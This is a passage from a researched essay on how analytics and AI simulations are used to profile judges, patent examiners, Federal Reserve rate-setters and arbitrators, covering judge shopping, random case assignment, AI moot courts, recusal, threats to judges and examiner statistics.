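The plaintiffs in the Amarillo abortion pill case needed to know only that the city had one federal judge and that he was deeply conservative. Reputation was also enough in Waco, in Victoria and for the lawyers in Alabama. New Atlas, a technology news site, nevertheless uses the Amarillo case to introduce its claim that AI has made judge shopping "a whole lot easier".

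These cases became famous because the judges had strong reputations. Forum shopping based on statistics would be harder to notice. Suppose a supplier could sue over an unpaid contract in either of two counties, and a profile showed that judges in one of them rarely dismiss such suits. Choosing that county would be unlikely to draw a complaint. The lack of known cases involving analytics is therefore only weak evidence that it plays no part.

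Many litigants have too little choice of court for a profile to matter. A column in Courthouse News describes a free sample from Bloomberg Law that compared how five federal judges, from New York, Illinois, Florida, Texas and California, had ruled in employment cases. The columnist could not think of a case in which anyone could choose among them.

Where plaintiffs can choose, wider access to profiles is fairer to small firms but not to defendants. In the example, defendants lose $1.5 million on average each time another plaintiff learns which judge to choose. Published rates may also put pressure on lawyers who would rather file close to home. Juan Proaño, who runs a civil rights organisation that has sued the Trump administration, told CBS News that it is "our job to find the best venue". A client who can see the figures may ask why their lawyer did not file in a more favourable court.

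Records that name judges also make it possible to prove that shopping takes place. Lex Machina could show the scale of the Waco problem because it counted cases by judge, and Vladeck's list is evidence of shopping only because it names the judge in each of the twenty suits. Hiding judges' identities from analysts would have hindered both much more than it would have hindered the Texas attorney general, who only had to know which judge sat in Victoria.

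### How far random assignment would go

Waco is the best evidence that courts can remove much of the harm by changing how they assign cases, without restricting data. New filings there fell by 71% once the chance of drawing Albright fell to about one in nine. Litigants cannot demand random assignment, because federal appeal judges have held that they have no constitutional right to it. Random assignment is also less common than people often assume. Macfarlane lists many exceptions, such as senior judges who choose which kinds of case to hear and courts that send prisoners' suits to designated judges.

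Random assignment between two judges, rather than among nine, still gives a plaintiff an even chance of drawing the preferred one. That may be enough to attract a case from a court where no judge is favourable. Combining divisions makes the pool of judges larger, but in a district the size of the Western District of Texas, which covers more than 92,000 square miles, it can send a local dispute to a judge hundreds of miles away. The Judicial Conference avoided much of this problem by limiting its policy to suits against government action, but as a result the policy does not cover patent and bankruptcy cases.

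Random assignment is also hard to combine with specialisation. Three days after the Waco order, two of the first four patent suits had gone to Judge Alia Moses, who had never handled one in nearly 20 years on the bench. Helmers and Love accept that a judge's experience in a technical field can benefit both sides. A court that wants experts will have a small panel of known judges, which is easy to profile. It could still assign cases randomly within the panel and make the panel as large as the supply of experts allows.

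Assigning cases to judges at random within one court doesn't stop plaintiffs from choosing between courts, as the growth of filings in East Texas shows. Anderson and Gugliuzza therefore propose a second reform for patent cases, which would limit where plaintiffs can file by division as well as by district. Suits against a company with an office in Austin but none in Waco would then be filed in Austin.

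Parties can still use a profile after a judge is assigned, even if the assignment is perfectly random. In the two-judge example, a claim worth $4.5 million before assignment is worth $3 million if the strict judge gets it and $6 million if the generous one does. If both sides have the figures, they will tend to settle near the new value. Two plaintiffs with identical claims but different judges will then receive very different sums, much as they would on average after a trial.

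If only the defendant has judge profiles, random assignment does not protect the plaintiff. Suppose the plaintiff still thinks the claim is worth $4.5 million. When the generous judge is assigned the case, the defendant offers that amount and the plaintiff accepts. When the strict judge is assigned, the defendant goes to trial, where the claim is worth $3 million. The plaintiff gets $3.75 million on average, losing $750,000 because the defendant has better information. Changing how courts assign cases would not close that gap, but giving plaintiffs better access to profiles or denying them to both sides would.

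## Can a profile be used to sway or intimidate the person profiled?

Once a court assigns a case, the lawyers on both sides know whom they have to persuade, and a profile can help them write a better brief. Lobbyists prepare for regulators in much the same way. A profile can also help someone who wants to sway a judge by means other than argument.

### Fitting an argument to the judge

New software makes it easier to learn what persuades a judge. Schlegel describes an app from NetDocuments, a company that stores documents for law firms. A firm feeds in thousands of judicial orders, and the software sorts them by outcome, type of motion and pattern of reasoning. A lawyer might learn that a judge usually rejects claims for lost profits when the plaintiff has no expert witness, and so hire one.

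Nobody has much reason to object to that, because the judge gets better evidence and the opponent can read and answer the same brief. An opponent who can't afford the software is at a disadvantage, but that is true of most things money buys in litigation.

Quoting a judge's earlier opinions works just as well when everyone can see why the lawyer is doing it, but a tactic that has no bearing on the merits may depend on the judge not knowing the reason. For example, a client who trusted Pre/Dicta's forecasts, which are based on who the people in the case are, might choose an advocate because she went to the judge's old law school, and would not want her to tell the judge why she was chosen.

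A profile can also make an advocate too cautious. Schlegel wonders whether analytics will make lawyers better or just overconfident, since arguments well outside a judge's usual pattern can succeed. A lawyer who drops a good argument because the judge has rejected similar ones usually can't raise it on appeal either, because appeal courts seldom consider points that nobody put to the trial judge. The profile then continues to look accurate because the judge never hears the argument that might have broken the pattern.

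### Rehearsing against an imitation of the judge

Lawyers often rehearse important hearings in a moot court, where colleagues play the judges. Neal Katyal used software from the company Harvey to prepare for *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the case in which the US Supreme Court struck down President Trump's tariffs in February 2026. Harvey says he has argued more than 50 cases there. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* (2026) quotes Katyal's description of a "bespoke AI" trained on every question the justices had asked at hearings in 25 years. In a TED talk, he compared its predicted questions with the ones the justices asked.

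Greil (2026), a law professor at the University of Texas, asks what exactly the software predicted. If it found only that the Chief Justice is an institutionalist, someone who cares about the Court's standing, Katyal could have read that in any commentary. Greil adds that software that predicts questions seems to be a completely different product from software that predicts votes. Examples in a talk of predicted questions that matched real ones also don't show how many predicted questions no justice asked.

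In Princeton CITP's *Facts & Fictions* (2026), a research team asks whether such simulators live up to the hype. The team reports a detailed test in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), using 62 Supreme Court cases argued in 2024. They gave language models the facts, the legal question, the transcript so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and asked them to write what that justice would say.

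The simulated questions looked convincing. When raters chose the more realistic of two possible remarks, the best simulator's remarks won 55.6% of their comparisons and the justices' real remarks won 41.1%, counting a tie as half a win. This doesn't mean the software outdoes the justices, because real justices sometimes make neutral comments or ask about procedure, while the models asked a pointed legal question at almost every turn. None of the raters had ever argued before an appeal court.

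A lawyer cares more about whether the rehearsal covers the issues that will come up at the hearing. The researchers had each of eight simulators respond to 30 opening statements as each of the nine justices, three times each. Five simulators touched on more than 60% of the issues raised at the real hearings, but the best one fully covered only 41%.

The simulators also often failed to object to bad answers. In some tests the researchers made the advocate break the rules of courtroom behaviour, and every simulator objected less than 40% of the time. In others the advocate gave up and argued the opponent's case, and the simulators objected less than 10% of the time. An advocate who rehearses against such a model may come away believing that a weak answer worked, when a real justice would have noticed the problem at once.

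There is little evidence that the models imitate particular justices. Adding a description of a justice's philosophy and politics to the instructions did not noticeably change how hostile the questions were. One model did produce more neutral questions as Chief Justice Roberts than as Justice Alito, which fits earlier research on the two men. But most of the measures test whether a question would suit any justice, rather than the particular one being imitated. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better on the same tests.

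Simulations of other officials have similar problems. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), language models imitating individual members leaned towards the centre-left, both in the votes they predicted and in how well they kept to a member's position after reading an altered debate. People may not notice such errors. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic meetings and court hearings and showed crowdworkers short real and simulated exchanges side by side. The crowdworkers spotted the simulations 60% of the time for a GPT model, 42% for Qwen and 36% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing.

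In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models play the members of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates, debate the options and vote. They report correct predictions for 15 of the 16 regular meetings in 2023 and 2024 (93.75%). The committee left rates unchanged at nine of those meetings, so always guessing "no change" would have been right 56% of the time. The improvement over that baseline is large, but 16 meetings is a small sample, and a model trained on later text may have read about the decisions.

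Opposing parties have the clearest reason to object when a lawyer simulates a judge. A human moot court tests a handful of arguments, whereas software could test a thousand versions of a paragraph and keep the one that the simulated judge accepts most often. If the simulation is poor, the lawyer learns only what persuades a language model, but if it is good, one side has practised on the judge without the judge's knowledge. TaxProf Blog calls the situation asymmetric because the Supreme Court itself avoids AI, and Justice Clarence Thomas has said of it, "I don't even know what that is."

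Simulators could also narrow an older gap in how well lawyers can prepare. Richer litigants hire former judges for rehearsals. Zhang and colleagues describe how Dale Ho, then a civil rights lawyer and now a judge, rehearsed in front of a mirror with questions on index cards. A cheap simulator would help someone in Ho's position most.

Some vendors simulate invented judges rather than real ones. Artificial Lawyer's *Pick Your AI Judges, Give Them A Spin!* (2026) describes BenchSim, which reads a lawyer's briefs, stages a video hearing before an invented judge with a "hot", "quiet" or neutral temperament, and scores the lawyer's performance out of 100. The writer would like versions of real judges, "if that were allowed", but wonders whether courts would then be tempted to let the copies decide cases. A judge could object before then, because a realistic copy would say things the judge never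 said, and someone could pass off a recording of it as genuine.

### Asking a judge to step aside

A party who thinks a judge is biased can seek recusal, meaning the judge's withdrawal from the case. US federal law requires judges to withdraw when someone could reasonably question their impartiality. Courts have resisted arguments that a very low grant rate shows bias. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a judge's rulings alone are almost never enough to show bias.

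In the Australian case *ALA15 v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2016), a visa applicant pointed out that the judge had ruled for the government in 252 of 254 migration cases. The appeal court rejected the argument because the applicant gave only the totals, without analysing the individual rulings.

The total also lacks a base rate. If the judge's colleagues ruled for applicants 2% of the time, a judge just like them would do so no more than twice in 254 cases about 12% of the time. If their rate was 10% and the cases were similar, luck could not explain the figure. Even then, the judge might hold a strict but lawful view of the statute. Only the rulings could show whether the judge ignored evidence or treated applicants with contempt.

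If a low rate of favorable rulings were enough for recusal, litigants could remove strict judges and so regain the choice of judge that random assignment denies them. Judges who wanted to keep their cases would also have a reason to stay near the average. Statistical challenges are therefore best used to identify which rulings an appeal court should read. Analytics make these challenges much cheaper to prepare, and even a failed one shows the judge that someone is tracking their rulings.

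### Public pressure and threats

Judges seldom defend their records in public, which makes them easy targets for campaigns that use statistics about their decisions. It is legitimate to criticize judges, including by citing their grant rates. But in NYU Law's *NYU's Rule of Law Lab and Berkeley Judicial Institute Document Surging Threats* (2026), the retired federal judge Jeremy Fogel says that public officials are increasingly willing to blur the line between robust debate and conduct that undermines the rule of law.

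In 2025, Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, offered a rough profile of some judges. According to CBS News, he called them "repeat players" in rulings against the government, said this was intentional and added "it's a war, man". Court records could test the claim. A judge may keep appearing in such cases because plaintiffs choose to file in that court, in which case the repetition reflects the plaintiffs' intentions rather than the judge's.

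Violent threats have mostly followed individual rulings that made the news. After Judge Jack McConnell of Rhode Island blocked a freeze on federal aid, his court received more than 400 abusive voicemails, including about six credible death threats (Johnson, 2025, *Federal judges facing threats after ruling against the Trump administration speak out*). After Judge John Coughenour ruled on birthright citizenship, armed deputies came to his door because a hoaxer had told them the judge had murdered his wife, CBS News reports. A bomb threat followed the next day.

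The table gives the U.S. Marshals Service's count of threats to federal judges, from *Protective Investigations* (2026). The federal fiscal year ends in September.

| Fiscal year | Threats to federal judges | Different judges threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 403 | 302 |
| 2023 | 630 | 455 |
| 2024 | 509 | 379 |
| 2025 | 564 | 396 |
| 2026, to 15 June | 347 | 266 |

There are about 2,600 active judges, so roughly one in seven received a threat in 2025 that led to an investigation. If threats continue at the pace of the first eight and a half months of 2026, the year will end with about 490, fewer than the year before. But the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Summary* (2026) reports that "security incidents of significant concern" involving judges rose 57% in fiscal 2025 and were on pace to rise again. The two measures may differ because the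 second covers only incidents that officials consider serious. Justice Elena Kagan told the Senate in July 2026 that the Supreme Court's police expected 38% more threats that year, according to Inkstick's *What's Driving Rising Threats Against US Judges*.

Interviews show how threats affect judges' work. One federal judge, who feared for the family's safety, spent nearly an hour considering a different ruling before deciding as the law required, according to ABC News' *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports* (2026). Another received more than 700 threatening calls after hearing an immigration case. The first account comes from the NYU and Berkeley study, which interviewed 34 judges between October 2025 and July 2026, Above the Law (2026) reports. Judges willing to talk about threats may have had worse experiences than others. A judge who did give way would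 be unlikely to admit it, so interviews can't show how often that happens. Thomson Reuters (2026), covering a panel of federal judges, describes the fear that violence will become "a silent presence" in deliberation.

In these accounts, a judge's name, a news report and a home address were enough to target someone, and none suggests that anyone used statistics to choose the target. The federal courts therefore want $19.8 million for a programme that helps judges and their families make their personal details harder to find online. NYU Law says that prosecutors rarely charge people for threats or for publishing judges' personal information, although federal law already forbids both.

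However, prediction could change the timing of intimidation. Angry people usually learn how a judge has ruled after the decision, when it is too late to prevent it, though they can still punish the judge. With a forecast of who is likely to cast the deciding vote, they could pressure that judge beforehand. A leaked draft gave similar advance notice in May 2022, when it showed that the Supreme Court was about to overturn the right to abortion. The following month, police arrested a person who had travelled to Justice Brett Kavanaugh's home with a gun, intending to kill him. A leaked draft is far more certain than any forecast, but public forecasts of individual justices' votes now appear for most major cases.

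### Do judges change their decisions when someone keeps score?

Many American states elect their trial judges or let voters decide whether to keep them. In *Accountability and Coercion*, Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon (2004) studied 22,095 criminal cases from the 1990s in Pennsylvania, where judges face such votes. They reasoned that voters know little about judges but are more likely to notice a sentence that looks too lenient than one that looks too harsh, which would lead judges to become stricter as a vote approaches. They found this pattern and attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 extra years of prison to it, or about a month to a month and a half per case.

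Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman found a similar pattern in Washington State in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (2013). Sentences for serious crimes were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning, and judges went above the range in the state's sentencing guidelines 50% more often. Christian Dippel and Michael Poyker later compared more states and found such cycles in only some of them.

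These studies show that judges respond to people who can remove them, even when those people have no detailed statistics. Profiles could strengthen this effect by making leniency easy to count. They could also weaken it, because a judge who has handed down 2,000 sentences is less vulnerable to one notorious case if voters can see that the others were reasonable.

Publishing grant rates may also draw judges towards the average. Suppose three judges grant 20%, 40% and 60% of similar claims, for an average of 40%. If critics attack only the most generous judge, who then moves to 40%, the average falls to 33%. If the two judges now above average move down to 33%, it falls to 29%. If critics keep attacking whoever is above average, all three end up close to 20%, even though nobody has shown that the strictest judge was right. A claimant who would originally have won before the most generous judge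 may then lose with the same evidence.

US immigration judges face pressure to be stricter, since the administration has justified dismissals by complaining of leniency. Those who stayed have on average become much stricter, but changes in policy and in the cases could explain much of that, so it doesn't prove that they were protecting their jobs. Federal trial judges have lifetime tenure, so they have less reason to fear a published table of their decisions.

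Awareness can also correct a real fault. Racial bias in basketball refereeing disappeared after it was publicized, and the publicity seems to have been the cause. The referees learned that they treated similar players differently because of race, which the rules do not allow. But a judge who learns only that their grant rate is 15 points below the court's average does not learn which rulings were wrong, and the easiest response is to change some of them arbitrarily. Feedback on particular kinds of mistake, such as rulings that appeal courts reversed for the same reason, would give a judge something to correct.

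### Is a prediction already a judgment?

Forecasts could change what courts do even if no judge ever changed a ruling. Markou argues that prediction collapses the distinction between anticipating a judgment and making one, and he objects that forecasts upset the order in which people act first and face judgment later. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, he traces that order to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart, Lon Fuller and Ronald Dworkin, who he says also assume that a court's public reasons settle afterwards what the law meant. Once forecasts guide the parties, he says, "reason-giving gives way to expectation management". He considers the loss of the old order a loss of freedom.

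The classic reply comes from Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge and later a Supreme Court justice, who wrote in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that by law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". People pay lawyers to learn when the courts will use force against them. On this view, a client who settles a case based on a lawyer's estimate is doing what clients have always done. The law is also supposed to be predictable, and Fuller himself wanted rules that people could know in advance.

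Holmes's answer works well for a single client, but it assumes that many lawyers make different predictions. Suppose a plaintiff claims $10 million and each side would spend $500,000 on a trial. The plaintiff's lawyer puts the chance of winning at 60%, so the plaintiff will not accept less than $5.5 million. The defendant's lawyer puts it at 40%, so the defendant will not pay more than $4.5 million. They go to trial, and a judge gives reasons that others can read. If both sides instead trust the same forecast of 50%, the plaintiff will accept at least $4.5 million and the defendant will pay up to $5.5 million, so they settle.

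Settling saves the parties a million dollars between them. But some cases reach judgment because lawyers disagree about the likely outcome, and a forecast that everyone shares removes that disagreement. Errors in the forecast then become harder to find. If a widely used product gives a new kind of claim a 10% chance when judges would accept it half the time, few lawyers will bring the claim, and the rulings that would correct the product will be slow to come. In Holmes's day, a stubborn or badly informed lawyer would have brought it anyway. Automated prediction changes the answer to this extent, and the effect grows as fewer products serve more of the market.

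This falls short of the collapse that Markou describes, because a forecast binds nobody and a party who distrusts it can still ask for a ruling. But for someone who can't afford a trial, the forecast may in practice settle the case. A lawyer's guess could do the same, although the client could at least ask the lawyer to explain it.

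## How are patent examiners, regulators and arbitrators profiled?

Outside the courts, the methods used to profile judges work best on patent examiners, because each examiner makes many similar decisions, most of the files are public, and economists have measured the differences between examiners for more than twenty years.

An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) searches the prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications, and decides whether the invention in an application is new and not obvious. The examiner usually starts by rejecting the application. The applicant then argues back or narrows the claims, which define what the patent would cover. Even after a "final" rejection, the applicant can amend again, pay for another round of examination or appeal, so applications fail mainly when applicants abandon them. An examiner's allowance rate is the share of finished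 applications that the examiner allowed.

### How an application reaches an examiner

Contractors give each patent application symbols that classify its technology. USPTO's *Routing and Docketing of Applications* (2022) describes software that compares these symbols with every examiner's "portfolio" and considers how much work each examiner has waiting. The office builds this profile by tallying the symbols on an examiner's earlier applications, and it measures expertise rather than leniency.

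The office introduced this system in October 2020 and paused it in August 2022, after examiners complained of receiving applications they were not qualified to handle, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification* (2023). The two contractors had average error rates of 19% and 27%, against a contractual limit of 10%. The office went back to an older set of symbols and, a year later, had no date for returning to the new ones.

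Under either system, an application's technology largely determines which group of examiners, called an art unit, receives it. Assignment within the unit is closer to random. For *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (2012), Lemley and Sampat interviewed about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors, and found that most of the supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number. Righi and Simcoe later found that examiners specialise even within art units, so assignment isn't purely random, but they found no sign that some examiners receive more important applications or broader claims.

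### What examiner statistics show

Cockburn, Kortum and Stern (2002), in *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?*, concluded that "there may be as many patent offices as there are patent examiners". The measured differences are smaller than this suggests. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that, across 298,441 patents, the examiner's identity explained 11.7% of the variation in citations from later patents and 8.3% of the variation in approval time, after allowing for technology and filing date. Because Cockburn, Kortum and Stern studied only issued patents, they could not compare how often examiners refused applications.

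Lemley and Sampat followed 9,960 patent applications filed in January 2001, of which 72% had become patents by June 2008. Within the same art unit, examiners with at least five years' experience had a grant rate 11 percentage points higher than those in roughly their first two years. The most experienced examiners were also more than twice as likely to grant a patent without first rejecting the application.

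Stronger applications don't easily explain why experienced examiners grant more patents. Lemley and Sampat looked at applications that companies also filed with the European Patent Office. American examiners of every experience level were about equally likely to grant the applications that Europe approved. But the American office also granted 525 of the 869 that Europe rejected, and experienced examiners were more likely to grant these. Lemley and Sampat don't treat the European decisions as correct.

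Time pressure seems to be part of the reason examiners grant more applications after a promotion. Promoted examiners get fewer hours for each application, and Frakes and Wasserman (2014) found in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications* that halving an examiner's time raised the grant rate by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. An examiner's record from before a promotion will therefore tend to understate a later applicant's chances.

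Differences between art units are much larger. *These Are the 20 Hardest and Easiest Art Units* (IPWatchdog, 2015) reports that allowance rates in 2015 ranged from 7.7% in one unit to 98.3% in another. Eight of the 20 strictest units belonged to a division that handles many applications for business methods, and the Supreme Court had ruled against a patent of that kind the year before. An article on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish, found many examiners with rates below 25% when the office's average was 73%, but many of those below 10% worked in units where low rates were normal. Examiners, like judges, are therefore most usefully compared with close colleagues.

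Sample size is less of a problem for profiles of patent examiners than for profiles of judges. The patent office examines more than 600,000 applications a year and employs nearly 9,000 examiners, so each handles almost 70 a year on average. After two years, an examiner whose true rate is 80% will nearly always have a recorded rate within about seven percentage points of it. Judge Casper's profile, by contrast, rested on nine patent motions in 25 years.

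Patent files don't show what a different examiner would have done with the same application. Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap in *The Patent Lottery* by having a language model play 14 examiners, each judging the same 100 applications. The share that an examiner granted, or would have granted with amendments, ranged from 7% for one strict type to 99.5% for the most lenient. The researchers chose the examiners' settings and told the strict ones to reject when in doubt, so this range is weak evidence of how much real examiners differ. The more interesting result is that the simulated examiners disagreed mostly over whether it would have been obvious to combine several earlier inventions.

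### How applicants use the figures

In Barnes & Thornburg's *Why Your Patent Examiner Has No Reason to Allow*, a patent lawyer describes running examiner statistics on every application to choose between an interview with the examiner, another round of examination and an appeal. IPWatchdog's *Innovative Use of Patent Examiner Statistics Improves Efficiency and Strengthens Portfolios* (2018) describes a case in which an examiner had combined six documents from different fields to argue that an invention was obvious, and arguing back had not helped. The lawyers saw that the examiner's allowance rate was 30% below the unit's average and advised an appeal.

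The choice between another round with the examiner, an appeal and giving up depends on the odds of each route. In 2025 the office's appeal board fully reversed the examiner in about 29% of the appeals it decided, according to *Introducing Data*, a post by the law firm acuityIP (ncassell, 2026). As an invented example, suppose a patent would be worth $20,000 and another round and an appeal would each cost $5,000. If the examiner's record suggests a 40% chance of success in another round, going on gains $3,000 on average. If it suggests 15%, going on loses $2,000 on average, while an appeal at 29% gains $800. If the patent is worth only $15,000, both routes lose money on average with the stricter examiner, and the applicant should give up. The 29% is probably too high for a typical rejection, since applicants appeal the ones they expect to overturn. Abandoned applications also count against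 the examiner's rate, so applicants who give up on a strict examiner make that examiner look even stricter in the next profile.

Other applicants act before they have an examiner, wording their claims so that the application goes to a friendlier art unit (group of examiners). Patently-O's *An Old Trick in the Patent Book* (2026) calls this targeted drafting and traces it back to Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent. When a lawyer at Fredrikson typed a claim for an imaginary mechanical invention into an analytics product, the group most likely to receive it allowed about 74% of applications and the next most likely about 57%. PatentAdvisor, a LexisNexis product, also suggests words to include or leave out, according to LexisNexis IP's *Strategic Drafting With Patent Analytics Tools*. Juristat, another vendor, now supplies examiner data to AI drafting software, as announced in IPWatchdog's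 *Juristat and Solve Intelligence Partner to Bring Real USPTO Prosecution Data* (2026).

The 17-point gap overstates how much applicants can gain by steering, because some of the gap comes from differences in the inventions each group receives. Steering can also change the patent itself. An applicant who avoids the business-method units by claiming a machine instead of a way of doing business may get a narrower patent, and may deserve it more.

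*Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner-shopping?* (Barber and Diestre, 2022) describes a practice that is harder to defend. The earlier patents that an applicant cites influence who examines the application. Firms are more likely to cite patents that lenient examiners handled before the office picks an examiner, and to hold back patents that tough examiners handled until afterwards. This resembles judge shopping, but with no opponent present to object. Barber and Diestre warn that some fields fill up with weaker patents as a result, harming competitors and the public.

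### What the patent office does with its own numbers

The USPTO also uses statistics on its examiners. Since fiscal 2026 it has aimed extra quality reviews at the areas of examination whose figures deviate most from the norm, while acknowledging that "statistics alone do not determine patent quality". This resembles using judges' records to choose which rulings to read, and it carries the same risk that examiners will move towards the average.

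The office also changes the behaviour that the profiles describe. In October 2025 it raised examiners' production target and limited their time for interviews with applicants. The overall allowance rate then fell from 81.9% to 78.5%, according to Juristat data in Datta and Shinbashi's *What the Fiscal Year 2026 (FY26) Examiner Performance Appraisal Plan (PAP) Means* (2026), though they caution that other policy changes may be responsible. Examiners are also leaving faster. In *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality* (November 2026), GAO reported annual attrition of 7.6%, up from 2.9% in fiscal 2020. A profile built on decisions from 2023 may therefore describe an examiner who has left or now works under different rules.

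### Central bankers and other regulators

Among regulators, central bankers attract the most attention, because their decisions move interest rates and therefore the price of almost every investment. The twelve voting members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee are seven governors and five presidents of regional reserve banks. Analysts call members who lean towards higher rates "hawks" and those who lean towards lower rates "doves". *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (2026) cites research that classifies members as hawks, doves or "swingers", who change sides.

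Recent projects build such labels into software. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) gives language-model agents hawkish or dovish beliefs and has them debate, because older models could not represent how members' views shift during a meeting. Hou and colleagues gave the members of their simulated committee economic data and the Beige Book, the Fed's regular survey of business conditions around the country. Their committee was right about 15 of 16 meetings. Both projects aim to predict the real committee's decision, which a simulation can get right even if it portrays individual members crudely, since a rate decision depends heavily on inflation and employment data that every member sees.

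Individual members are much harder to test because they vote seldom and rarely dissent. The committee holds eight regular meetings a year, and most regional presidents vote only every second or third year. A member who dissents in one vote out of 20 would have about a two-in-three chance of going a year without dissenting, while a member who dissents in one out of five would have about a one-in-six chance. A year without a dissent is therefore some evidence about a member, but an analyst would need many years of votes to tell the two apart with confidence, and one of them may leave before then.

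Members also debate and move towards consensus before voting, so a vote with the majority may conceal disagreement. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), on the committee's deliberations, cites research that tries to measure this "hidden dissent". The Fed publishes full transcripts only after about five years, so in the meantime investors study speeches. This scrutiny partly suits central bankers, who usually want markets to understand them because an expected interest rate rise does less damage than a surprise, whereas few judges would want the parties to know the ruling in advance.

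Models of named commissioners or drug reviewers seem to be much rarer. Drug reviewers work in teams and the agency makes the decision, so there is often no personal record to count. Commissioners' votes are recorded by name, but they vote on a small number of very different matters, and party often predicts their votes well enough. A lobbyist's profile of a commissioner is therefore probably a file of speeches, former jobs and past votes, with few statistics. It can help the lobbyist decide whom to visit and what to bring up. Lobbyists may usually ask to meet a commissioner about a proposed rule, whereas litigants may not talk privately to the judge. Investors can use the same information to trade before a decision, without influencing anyone, and some bet on the decision itself.

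### Arbitrators

Companies that trade across borders often agree to settle disputes through arbitrators. Their lawyers research the candidates, but most awards (arbitrators' decisions) are confidential, so the lawyers have to ask around. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Market for Arbitrators and the Market for Lemons* (2020) points out that large firms with many cases do this best. Such a firm may also hold hundreds of awards from its own past cases. People are franker with those they know, so two opposing lawyers could ask the same person about the same arbitrator and get different answers, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The International Arbitrator Information Project* (2012).

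Catherine Rogers, a law professor, founded Arbitrator Intelligence to narrow this gap. It sent parties and their lawyers a questionnaire about how long a case took, which documents the arbitrators ordered the parties to hand over, how they ruled on jurisdiction and how they calculated damages. From 2020 it sold the results as reports on individual arbitrators.

Many arbitrators disliked the idea of a "TripAdvisor for arbitrators", according to Conventus Law (2018), because they expected losing parties to give poor reviews. The worry is reasonable when samples are small. Suppose winners always give 8 out of 10 and losers 4, however well the arbitrator behaved. An arbitrator reviewed by five losers and one winner averages 4.7, while one reviewed by five winners and one loser averages 7.3. Factual questions, such as how many months the award took, are much less prone to this problem.

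The objections concerned accuracy more than the idea of profiling a named person. It is less clear why the project, Arbitrator Intelligence, closed in July 2024. Rogers (2024) wrote in *Arbitrator Intelligence is Dead! Long Live arbitrator intelligence!* that information about arbitrators had grown enormously but remained "partial, fragmented, and not equally available". One likely obstacle is that the firms with the most information had the least reason to share it, because their private files gave them an advantage.

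Wider profiling could reduce that advantage, but it might also affect how arbitrators decide. Arbitrators depend on future appointments, and one with a published record of awarding modest damages may get less work from claimants. But they already have reason to protect their reputations with the large firms that appoint them most often. A public record would at least let the other side see the same pattern of decisions.

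### What differs between the roles

The table compares the roles on four points.

| Role | Can the parties choose the person? | Are the records public? | Similar decisions each year | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal trial judge | Only indirectly, through where they file | Mostly | Often few of any one kind | Lifetime tenure |
| US patent examiner | Only indirectly, through wording and citations | Mostly | Almost 70 | Employee whose superiors review the work |
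| Federal Reserve rate-setter | No | Votes soon, transcripts after about five years | Eight at most, apart from emergencies | Fixed term, free of government orders on rates |
| Arbitrator | Yes | Mostly not | Usually few | Must be impartial, but depends on appointments |

Fairness between the parties depends most on whether they can choose who decides their case. Patent examiners are closer to judges than to arbitrators in this respect, because parties usually can't choose them. Who can build a profile depends on which records are public. Anyone with a subscription can look up an examiner, but only insiders know most arbitrators' records, so keeping those records secret benefits large firms at least as much as it benefits the arbitrators.

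Statistics about an official are reliable only if they cover enough decisions. Patent examiners make enough decisions for a reliable profile, but rate-setters make too few. Investors have far more money at stake in rate-setters' decisions, so demand for a profile doesn't show that it is reliable.

An official's independence determines who may legitimately put pressure on them. Patent examiners owe applicants impartiality, and in March 2026 the USPTO lowered the value of shares an examiner may hold before they must step aside from a case. But an examiner's superiors may also check and correct the work. *Squires Hits Pause On Unpopular Examiner Sign-Off Policy* (Schliep, 2026) reports that in autumn 2025 the office began requiring supervisors to approve some first decisions by examiners who normally sign their own, and that it paused the policy the following May. A chief judge who demanded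 the same of a federal trial judge would be interfering with judicial independence.

Supervision can change outcomes in ways that are hard to see in a profile. When Jang and colleagues told their simulated examiners about quality audits and the career risks of a wrong grant, the four moderate types became 13 to 21 points less favourable to applicants, while the most lenient type hardly changed. Real examiners may react differently, but the direction of the change fits the Barnes & Thornburg lawyer's complaint that examiners face consequences for wrongly allowing a patent but none for wrongly rejecting one, unless the applicant pays to appeal.

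US immigration judges decide individual cases as other judges do, but they answer to superiors as patent examiners do. A table of their grant rates helps an asylum seeker's lawyer prepare, but it can also help the government decide which judges to dismiss.

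## Should people be able to bet on rulings, official decisions and referees' calls?

An investor who predicts an interest rate decision usually trades an asset whose price depends on it, such as a bond. On a prediction market, people trade contracts on the decision itself. Each contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 35 cents implies a chance of about 35%.

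Suppose a contract pays $1 if the petitioner wins a Supreme Court case. If it sells for 35 cents and a trader's model puts the chance of a win at 50%, the contract is worth 50 cents on average, and the trader expects to make 15 cents on each one, before fees.

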